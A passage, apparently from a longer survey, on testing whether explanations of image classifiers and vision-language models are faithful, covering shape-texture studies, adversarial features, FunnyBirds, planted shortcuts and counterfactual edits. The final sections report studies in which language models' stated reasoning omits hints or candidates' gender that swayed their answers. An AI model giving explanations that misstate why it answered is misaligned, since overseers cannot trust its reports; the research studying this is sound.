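| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The older-style ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy with little texture left but only 28 per cent with local shape disrupted, which suggests that it doesn't recognise cats by their fur alone. With better training, the same network kept 62 per cent when local shape was disrupted. People kept 76 per cent, so most of the original gap wasn't due to the network's architecture. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. EfficientNet and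 MobileNetV3, two newer CNNs designed to need little computation, did slightly worse than the older-style ResNet50 with local shape disrupted, keeping 24 and 22 per cent.

The 28 per cent figure counts an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues accepted whichever category came top, the figure rose to 36 per cent. Shuffling also leaves straight seams between the pieces, which real photographs don't have, so part of the loss may occur because the pictures look unfamiliar. To check this, they drew the seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7 per cent with real shuffling. The seams alone affected ConvNeXtV2 much less. It kept 91 per cent with them and 35 per cent with shuffling, so its result is better evidence about shape.

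### Preferring a cue and relying on it

The two designs can give conflicting results without either being wrong, because a cue-conflict test measures preference and a suppression test measures reliance. Preference is which cue the classifier follows when two cues point to different classes. Reliance is how much worse the classifier does on ordinary pictures when one cue is weakened.

A hypothetical classifier chooses between "cat" and "elephant" by giving two points to the animal whose outline is present and three to the animal whose texture is present. On the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" always wins by three points to two, so a cue-conflict test would indicate a complete preference for texture. In an ordinary cat photograph, both cues favour "cat". If the fur's texture is removed, "cat" still wins by two points to nil, so a suppression test that counts correct labels would indicate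 no reliance on texture.

The cat sentence is about an ordinary photograph, in which a cat wouldn't have elephant skin, so reliance is closer to what a listener wants to know. But the example also shows that the redundancy problem weakens suppression tests. This classifier gives texture more points than anything else, and the test misses this because the outline alone is enough to produce the right label.

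There is also the question of whether two alterations are equally severe. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling may simply destroy more of what distinguishes the categories than smoothing does. A network would then lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it didn't depend on shape any more than on texture. They estimate the damage with fixed, hand-designed measurements of each picture, which don't depend on the networks under test. J is the spread between categories in these measurements divided by the spread within them:

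damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, so they concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

Matching the damage is a good idea, but it probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They used plain blur instead of a filter that spares edges, and warping instead of shuffling. In their pilot test, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping; ResNet50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72 per cent under warping. Blur also removes some shape along with texture, so blurring a cat photograph enough to hide the texture of the fur will hide the whiskers too. In Burgert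 and colleagues' own measurements, blur left 66 per cent of the shape information intact, compared with 80 per cent for the edge-sparing filter.

Which cue matters more is still disputed, and the answer may depend on the tool used to remove the cue. Ordinary CNNs do seem to use both. These experiments don't rule out that a classifier could rely on features such as fur or whiskers.

### Patterns that people cannot see

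Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks can also classify photographs by patterns that, unlike shape and texture, people can't see.

Their starting point was the adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, although a classifier now gives it a different label. Many researchers had regarded these as glitches. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the tiny changes tamper with patterns that really do predict the class. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

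average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robust if this stays true even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to every picture:

average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust". It helps with ordinary photographs, but an invisible change can reverse it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a test of whether classifiers can learn from patterns that people don't notice. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then stored it under the new label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures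 correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing.

In the new network's training data, recognisable cats had the label "cat" only by chance. The invisible alteration was almost the only connection between the pictures and their labels. Gabriel Goh later found that a little visible information could have leaked through, enough to explain a small part of the network's accuracy.

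A stricter version of the experiment controls for the leak. Every picture in a class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible features would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, but the network trained on these pictures got 43.7 per cent right.

Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. They conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful". If part of a cat score comes from a non-robust feature, neither "whiskers" nor any other everyday word correctly names that part, because people coined those words for things they can perceive. A complete list of the relevant pixel values might be a true reason, but the listener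 would learn nothing from it.

The experiment shows that these patterns exist and that a network can classify photographs reasonably well using them alone. An ordinary classifier can also learn from the whiskers in its training photographs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of that classifier's cat score comes from these patterns.

Some of the patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with features people recognise. A faint pattern that seems meaningless by itself might be part of how fur looks at a very fine scale, in which case a classifier that named "fur" would be roughly right. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether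 people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiments and again got networks that worked on ordinary photographs. They also showed that some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one trained network rather than a real pattern in the data. When they built examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, small random changes such as cropping and rotation restored the original label in about 86 per cent of cases, compared with under 5 per cent for normal adversarial examples. A classifier's sensitivity to an invisible change therefore does not by itself show that it learned a real pattern that people can't see.

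### Do newer models still do this?

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, including versions of CLIP and of SigLIP, another vision-language model, for traces of how a photograph was taken and saved. An encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers for later steps to use. From these numbers alone, a simple classifier could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had undergone, although people can hardly see the differences. Its accuracy was over 80 per cent for the vision-language models.

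An encoder can store such a trace without relying on it, so they also tested whether the trace affects the output. They took 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene shot with a smartphone and with an older digital camera, and used the encoders to find each photograph's partner among other pictures. One encoder was almost perfect at this but dropped below 85 per cent when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched. In a separate test, a classifier labelled each picture by its most similar stored examples. With some encoders, its accuracy changed considerably when compression differed systematically between the right class and the wrong ones. The effect was usually slight when compression varied at random, which is more realistic.

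In Ramos and colleagues' tests, vision-language models were the group most sensitive to compression, although one of them, CLIP, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. A model can thus resemble people in its use of shape, texture and colour and still respond to something they would never notice. A person could understand the reason "It was saved at the same quality as the cat pictures" but couldn't check it by looking at the photograph. Ramos and colleagues did not test commercial assistants that accept images.

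Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared gradient-based heatmaps from hundreds of networks with maps of the regions that people consider important for recognising an object. Agreement rose with accuracy for years, then fell as networks approached and passed human accuracy, apparently because they had begun to use features such as backgrounds and watermarks. However, gradient-based heatmaps can be poor evidence of what a network relies on, as the previous section explained.

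In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can put a network's internal features into words. They analysed responses from 377 people, some of whom saw pictures that strongly activate a feature and wrote a short description of it. The study compared an image classifier trained in the traditional way with four newer general-purpose models of similar size. Descriptions of the newer models' features agreed less with each other and fitted the pictures less well. People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though their descriptions of its features agreed least, so people can name a feature confidently without agreeing on the name.

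### From an average to one photograph

All these experiments measure averages over many pictures, which hide a lot of variation. Burgert and colleagues repeated their test on a basic ResNet50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 88 per cent of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that results on the merged pictures vary strongly from object to object.

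The cues these experiments alter are also much broader than the features an explanation names. Cutting a photograph into 36 pieces breaks up the whiskers, but also the eyes, the ears and the edge of the sofa, so any of these could be responsible if the label changes. The whiskers may have mattered even if the label stays "cat", because accuracy doesn't drop when the score falls from .93 to .60 and the label remains the same.

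A network that depends heavily on local shape could therefore have labelled this particular cat without any help from its whiskers.

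## Synthetic images in which the right explanation is known

To find out whether whiskers decided the label of one cat photograph, a tester has to edit them out cleanly and guess what else in the picture might have mattered. Researchers avoid both problems by using a program to draw the pictures. If they choose the features that determine the class, they know every correct reason for the label in advance. The program can also draw the same animal without one part, showing whatever was behind that part. The researchers can then compare an explanation with a known answer.

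### Fifty invented birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They designed 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 kinds of feet, 3 kinds of eyes and 9 tails, then picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random. A program attaches the five parts to a plain body, varies the viewpoint and lighting, and adds a few objects to the background. It produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds. With all five parts missing, classification was no better than guessing, so the background does not reveal the species.

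If a network were trained only on complete birds, a bird without a beak would be as unlike its training images as a cat with a grey box on it. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, from each bird in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so the training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. Altered images then resemble the training data, which Hase and colleagues achieved for text by putting gaps into the training examples.

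The design settles which parts define a species, but not which of them a network learns to use. If only one species has a certain tail, a network could recognise that species by its tail alone. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explanation methods, avoids this uncertainty by using handcrafted models, whose rules are known, like those of the invented cat classifier. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and assumes that the networks rely on the shapes because they reach accuracies of about 99 per cent.

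Hesse and colleagues measure a part's importance to the trained network as the fall in the network's raw score for the bird's species when the program redraws the picture without that part. This is comprehensiveness for a single feature, but redrawing removes the feature much more cleanly than is possible in a photograph.

### One bird through the test

Suppose a network identifies a bird correctly, and a heatmap gives each pixel a weight for its supposed importance to the result. A tester removes each part of the bird in turn and records how much the network's score falls. The tester also adds up the heatmap's weights over each part's pixels. The numbers here are invented.

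| Part | Fall in score when removed | Share of heatmap weight |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 30% |
| Tail | 3.0 | 40% |
| Wings | 2.5 | 15% |
| Feet | 1.0 | 5% |
| Eyes | 0.5 | 10% |

The single-deletion test compares only the order of the parts. The heatmap swaps the beak with the tail and the feet with the eyes, so four parts are one place off. The standard formula for rank correlation, with d for the difference in rank and n for the number of parts, gives:

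ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

To get a number between 0 and 1, the test halves this and adds a half, which makes 0.9. The method's correctness is the average over all test images. A random order would average 0.5, so a correctness of 0.55 is only slightly better than chance.

A plain list such as "It has a curved beak and a red tail" doesn't rank its parts, so this test can't score it. Lists can still get a score for completeness, which combines four checks:

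- The list should cover a set of parts that is enough to identify the species.
- The label should stay the same when only the listed parts are left.
- The label should change when the listed parts are gone.
- The list should leave out anything whose removal lowers the score by less than 5 per cent.

The last check counts as much as the other three together, so that an explanation cannot score well just by listing every part. For a heatmap, a part counts as listed if it has more than a certain share of the total weight.

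The third measure is contrast. The tester picks two wrong species. One might share the bird's beak and feet, and the other its wings and tail. The method then explains the network's score for each species. The first explanation should give more weight to the beak and feet, and the second to the wings and tail. Guessing gives 0.5 here too.

### How the 24 combinations did

Hesse and colleagues applied six methods to two CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and to ViT, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Two more methods work only on ViT. The last four combinations use networks designed to supply their own explanations. Cells with three numbers give the results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT, in that order.

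| Method | How it works | Completeness | Correctness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | adds up gradients along a path from a baseline | 0.95 / 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.91 |
| The same, unsigned | ignores whether a weight is positive or negative | 0.97 / 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | makes a coarse map from a late layer | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.78 / 0.48 |
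| RISE | hides random areas and records the scores | 0.79 / 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Input×Gradient | multiplies each pixel by its gradient | 0.84 / 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.80 / 0.67 |
| LIME | fits a simple model to altered copies | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.90 | none | none |
| Rollout (ViT) | combines attention weights across layers | 0.81 | 0.76 | none |
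| Chefer LRP (ViT) | traces the score back through the layers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| BagNet | adds up evidence from small patches | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos network | aligns its weights with the input | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| X-DNN | leaves out the fixed offsets | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| ProtoPNet | compares patches with stored examples | 0.75 | 0.24, later 0.75 | 0.46, later 0.56 |

LIME has no correctness or contrast scores because, in the form used here, it only marks pixels as important or not. Rollout has no contrast score because it can't tailor its explanation to a particular species.

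BagNet had the best average over the three measures, 0.90, and Input×Gradient was among the weakest methods on every network. Most methods listed the right parts fairly well but ranked them badly. On ResNet-50, the five methods with a correctness score got between 0.53 and 0.59, barely better than ordering the parts at random, although the network classified almost every bird correctly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may measure relative importance unreliably, or that a heatmap may be too simple a description of what the network does. Poor ranking matters less for a sentence like the one on DARPA's slide, which only lists features and doesn't say which mattered most.

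Changes to the measurement alone moved ProtoPNet's explanations from last place to first for correctness. Hesse and colleagues had attributed the original score of 0.24 partly to poor localisation. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, then found an error in the published code, and correcting it raised the score to 0.75. They also objected that FunnyBirds drew ProtoPNet's explanations as boxes filled with a single value. With the finer maps from which ProtoPNet derives the boxes, correctness rose to 0.83, the highest of any combination in the table.

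Hesse and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that removing one part at a time assumes each part acts separately. A real network may not work that way, especially when parts are redundant. They defend the assumption by arguing that most explanations also give each feature its own weight and don't describe combinations.

### Planting a false cue

FunnyBirds tests whether an explanation identifies features that ought to matter. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the class itself, such as the sofa behind a cat. To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need a different experiment in which they deliberately add one to the training data.

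In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each experiment, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag.

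They then checked that the network had learned to rely on the cue. They took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. If more than 85 per cent changed, they called the network "spurious". A "normal" network had to stay below 10 per cent for every cue and class. The tag is therefore the right explanation of a spurious network's output for a tagged X-ray.

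The study used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare heatmaps. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weakly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar, and above 0.75 highly similar. The four heatmap methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backprop (which keeps only positive signals as it traces the score back through the network).

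When the cue was a tag and the tester knew to look at a tagged image, the heatmaps did reasonably well. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all three tasks. Blur has no edges of its own and covers a large area, so even a correct heatmap might make a viewer think the background objects mattered.

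The heatmaps also gave false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient's heatmap had a similarity to the ideal one of 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal network, which ignores the tag. The other three methods distinguished the networks only slightly better. A bright spot on the tag was therefore almost no evidence that the dog classifier relied on it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

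A person checking a classifier may not know that a hospital tag matters and may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' heatmaps for untagged images. With Guided Backprop, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so the spurious network's heatmaps looked much like a normal network's. With the other methods it was 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure too, but the scores alone don't prove it, because the heatmaps did differ. The stronger argument is that someone with only one network has no normal heatmap to compare, and a difference by itself wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the image.

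Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the network was relying on something else. The other kind lists the training images that most influenced an output. For a tagged X-ray, the list contained more tagged images when the network relied on the tag, but someone had to choose a tagged X-ray first.

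Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's outputs, and others also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious network.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible false cues | Told about them |
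|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

All three kinds of explanation made people more cautious, but without a warning the typical answer was the midpoint of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the network. People who saw the influential training images gave the normal network a 3 as well, so caution was not always a sign of insight.

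*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response that scores explanations differently, argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as revealing a cue. Explanations of a network that relies on a spurious cue may differ measurably from those of a normal network, even if a person who sees only one of them would notice nothing.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) tries to find unexpected cues automatically in vision-language models. One model writes captions for a collection of images, and another extracts every object, property and setting that the captions mention. The method then looks for those that the tested model wrongly associates with a query. It could identify a sofa as such a cue even if nobody had thought to test for sofas. It seems less suited to finding cues such as blur or image compression, which captions rarely mention.

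### Newer models and other kinds of data

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in a model that answers questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. They trained the same type of model on two sets of pictures. In the first set, some red squares are not to the left of the circle, so the model has to use the circle's position. In the second, all the red squares are to its left, so the model only has to count them. The model trained on the second set was right every time on pictures of that kind and 49 per cent of the time on the other kind. On questions with two reference objects, its accuracy fell to 8 per cent.

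A faithful explanation should give the blue circle weight only for the model that uses it. Belsare and colleagues measured what share of a heatmap's weight fell on the objects relevant to the full question. One method, MultiViz, gave about 0.44 for both models. Another, MultiSHAP, gave 0.616 for the model that used positions and 0.689 for the one that didn't, so its heatmaps made the model that ignored positions look like the better reasoner. Both models are small and were built for the experiment, so it doesn't directly test today's commercial assistants.

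Researchers still use FunnyBirds to test new explanation methods, as in *ConEx* (2026). In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended it by turning the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and the silhouettes' outlines into series of numbers. They also added a table of artificial data. They scored nine explanation methods by overlap with the known answer, where 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.38 on the silhouettes and 0.52 on the series. The plain gradient scored 0.98 on the table.

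That last success is less impressive because of how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance for the table. They used the change in output when the feature's value drops by one step out of a hundred, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. On the silhouettes, they measured importance by removing whole body parts, and the same method reached only 0.38. The "known answer" therefore depends on how researchers define importance.

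### From cartoon birds to photographs

For photographs, the right explanation isn't known. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 heatmap methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measures, among other things, whether a heatmap falls on the labelled object. But a network may be relying on the background, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score badly.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted their single-deletion test to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and compared how much the network's score fell with the weight the heatmap gave that patch. Before the test, they trained each network further on photographs, half of which had one random patch blanked out, so that blank patches would not be new to it. This barely changed the accuracy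 of most networks.

The reported scores are plain correlations, for which 0 means no relation. The best of the general-purpose methods on ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients, reached 0.25. On the cartoon birds, the standard version scored 0.59 for correctness with the same type of network, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. The poor ranking there was therefore not specific to cartoons. BagNet again did far better, at 0.797, but it classified only 68 per cent of the photographs correctly, against 77 per cent for ResNet-50.

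Other findings on the birds did not carry over to photographs. On the birds, four of the five methods that could rank parts ranked them better on the vision transformer than on ResNet-50, but on photographs they generally did worse on the transformer. The best baseline for Integrated Gradients also changed, from a black image to a uniform one. Someone who chose a method for photographs by its results on birds could easily pick the wrong one.

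A method's failure on simple synthetic images is more informative than its success. Hesse and colleagues argue that a method should at least give truthful explanations of networks trained on their synthetic birds, and they recommend testing it on photographs as well. Passing shows only that the method works on images without fur, in which the background never predicts the species and each part is easy to separate from the rest.

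The bird species also differ only in beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, so any proper reason for a label can be given by naming those parts. Nobody can guarantee that a list of named features is complete for cats, especially since networks can use patterns that people don't see. The test on photographs uses patches instead of named features, and a patch, like a bright spot on a heatmap, has no name.

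## Tests of explanations written in sentences

Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation names features, so a tester knows what to look for in a photograph and what to change. Early studies of written explanations for neural image classifiers checked only whether the explanation matched the picture and the class. Later studies change the named feature, or something the explanation leaves out, and check whether the output changes.

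### "This is a western grebe because..."

Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to complete sentences like the one about the grebe. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. Each photograph came with five sentences in which people described the bird without trying to explain why it belonged to its species.

A finished classifier, which was right 84 per cent of the time, identified the species first. A second network then received the classifier's numbers for the photograph, along with the name of the species, and wrote a sentence one word at a time. Its training had two goals:

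- Fitting the image. The network sees the beginning of a person's sentence and has to predict the next word. Training raises the probability it gives to the word the person used.
- Identifying the class. The network writes a sentence of its own, and a third network, which sees only that sentence, guesses the species. The reward is the probability that this guess gives to the right species.

Training minimises a combination of the two, in which λ sets the weight of the second goal:

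loss = −log p(person's sentence | image, species) − λ × average of p(species | generated sentence)

A sentence such as "This is a white bird with grey wings" earns little reward because it fits many species. The second goal is hard to meet. Even when the third network was given sentences written by people, it identified the species only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing.

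Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four simpler ones. One measure, CIDEr, counts the word sequences that a generated sentence shares with people's sentences about the same photograph, and gives rare sequences more weight. For another measure, class rank, they ranked all 200 species by how closely people's sentences about each species matched the generated sentence, and noted the right species' position. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five systems' sentences for 91 photographs by how well they explained the species.

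| What the sentence network used | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank, 1–200 (lower is better) | Experts' mean rank, 1–5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only ("description") | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Species name only ("definition") | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image and species name | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image, with the second goal | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Image and species name, with the second goal | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

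The full system did best on every measure, but its lead in the experts' ranking was small. Its average rank was 2.78, only slightly better than 3, the average across all five systems. The experts ranked the definition system second, although it never receives the photograph and writes the same sentence for every bird of a species. A sentence can evidently seem like a good explanation of a photograph without depending on the photograph.

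None of these measures tests whether the classifier relied on the features named in the sentence. CIDEr and the class rank compare the sentence with what people wrote, and the bird watchers judged how well it explained the species. Nobody removed the red eye from an image of a grebe and ran the classifier again to see whether the label changed. The sentence network also starts writing after the classifier has finished, so the sentence cannot have influenced the label.

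Hendricks and colleagues also gave the sentence network the wrong species name. When they labelled a cliff swallow a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the network wrote that it had "a red belly and a blue head", though the photograph showed neither colour. The photograph still had some influence, because when they gave an orange-yellow Baltimore oriole the same false label, the network described it as red and yellow, which is close to its real colours. But the classifier mislabels about one photograph in six, and in those cases the sentence may name features of the wrong species, which would make the mistake harder to notice.

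### Checking that the named parts are there

Even when the 2016 system labelled a photograph correctly, it could mention a feature that is typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. An example would be "It has claws" for a cat with its claws retracted. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a check for this error.

The older system writes 100 candidate sentences for each photograph. A program splits them into phrases such as "red beak", and another model finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase. A network called a phrase-critic then scores how well the whole sentence fits the photograph. It learned from pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a changed detail, such as "black head" instead of "red head". The new system discards clumsy sentences and shows the remaining one with the highest score.

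Crowd workers checked the results for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 61.97 per cent of the new system's sentences, compared with 52.10 per cent of the old one's, so more than a third of the new sentences named something that wasn't in the photograph. In one case, the system described a bird's black beak as red when the bird was holding a red fruit.

The phrase-critic compares a sentence with the photograph, so it tests whether the named feature is present. It would accept "It has whiskers" for any cat with visible whiskers, even if the classifier had relied on a sofa in the photograph to recognise the cat. The 2018 system can also generate reasons why a bird is not some other species, for example that it isn't a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. It picks that feature because the phrase fits the photograph badly. It doesn't test whether a long flat bill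 would have made the classifier choose "cormorant".

### Editing the photograph and asking again

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, do test reliance. They treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis about the model and try to refute it. One of their examples is about a cat:

1. The tester asks a vision-language model a question about a photograph and then asks for the reason. Asked for the cat's breed, the model answered "Domestic Shorthair" and cited the pattern and markings of the coat.
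2. A language model extracts the feature that the explanation presents as decisive and writes an instruction for changing it. Here the instruction was to give the cat a Siamese coat, with dark ears, face and tail.
3. An image-editing model carries out the instruction, ideally without changing anything else.
4. The tester asks the same question about the edited photograph. The model now answered "Siam" and cited the darker ears, face, paws and tail.

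A language model then judges whether the new answer is consistent with the edit and whether the new explanation reflects the edit, giving each a mark of 0 or 1. The score is the product of the two marks, so it is 1 only when both are 1, as in the cat example.

In an example that scored 0, the model said the sport was rugby because the ball was oval. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval.

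Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 photograph-question pairs, with one edit per pair. The average scores were 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision, 0.504 for Pixtral, 0.556 for InternVL3, 0.559 for Qwen 2.5 VL and 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all five.

The scores depend heavily on the language model that runs the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the features and judged the answers, but 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did both. That difference is slightly larger than Flash's lead over the next-best model. Changing the image editor affected the scores much less. Ding and colleagues sensibly recommend using the more powerful language model, but the higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The judge that gave it also came from the same company as the model being judged.

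### What a pass or a fail can mean

A high score is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. The instructions for step 2 call for an edit that will change the original answer or explanation. Once the cat has a Siamese coat, "Siamese" is the right answer. A model that ignored the coat the first time, and perhaps guessed a common breed, would also answer "Siamese" if it could see the new colouring. So the test partly measures how well the model perceives pictures, and a model that perceives them well can pass even if it made up its first explanation after choosing its answer.

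An edit that leaves the right answer unchanged avoids this problem. A cat without whiskers is still a cat, so if removing the whiskers stops the model from answering "cat", it probably relied on them. If it still answers "cat", the whiskers may have been redundant, and a one-word answer doesn't show whether the model became less confident. The judge is told to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency, so redundancy counts against the explanation.

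Perhaps the model still answered "rugby" because the rest of the scene, including the kicking tee, was enough. That can't explain why it described a round ball as oval. Unless the edit was hard to see, the oval shape seems to have come from the label "rugby", as the red belly came from the label "painted bunting".

The edits can also change too much. The instructions require each edit to alter only one key element, but one of their examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and his hose into a cello. If the answer changes, the tester can't tell which of the two alterations caused it.

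### Hidden hints

Text is easier to edit than a photograph, so most tests of stated reasons use language models that answer written questions. In a hidden-hint test, the researcher adds to the question a cue that shouldn't decide the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the remark and C without it, the remark changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Like the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues planted in X-rays, the hint lets the researcher know one cause of the output in advance.

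Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and it became a standard test. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the written working did not always reflect how the models reached their answers.

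A hidden hint tests whether an explanation leaves out something important, but the test covers only the one omission the researcher planned, and it works only on models that follow the hint. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, fewer and fewer models do. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

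Success on questions with hints may not extend to ordinary questions either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for training models to explain themselves that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints and by 2 points on more general questions.

### Two candidates for a nursing job

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) looks for influences that are already in the question. In its example, GPT-3.5 has to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A is a 54-year-old man and candidate B is a 26-year-old woman, and each has a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills in 85 per cent of cases and their ages in 62 per cent, but never mentioned their genders.

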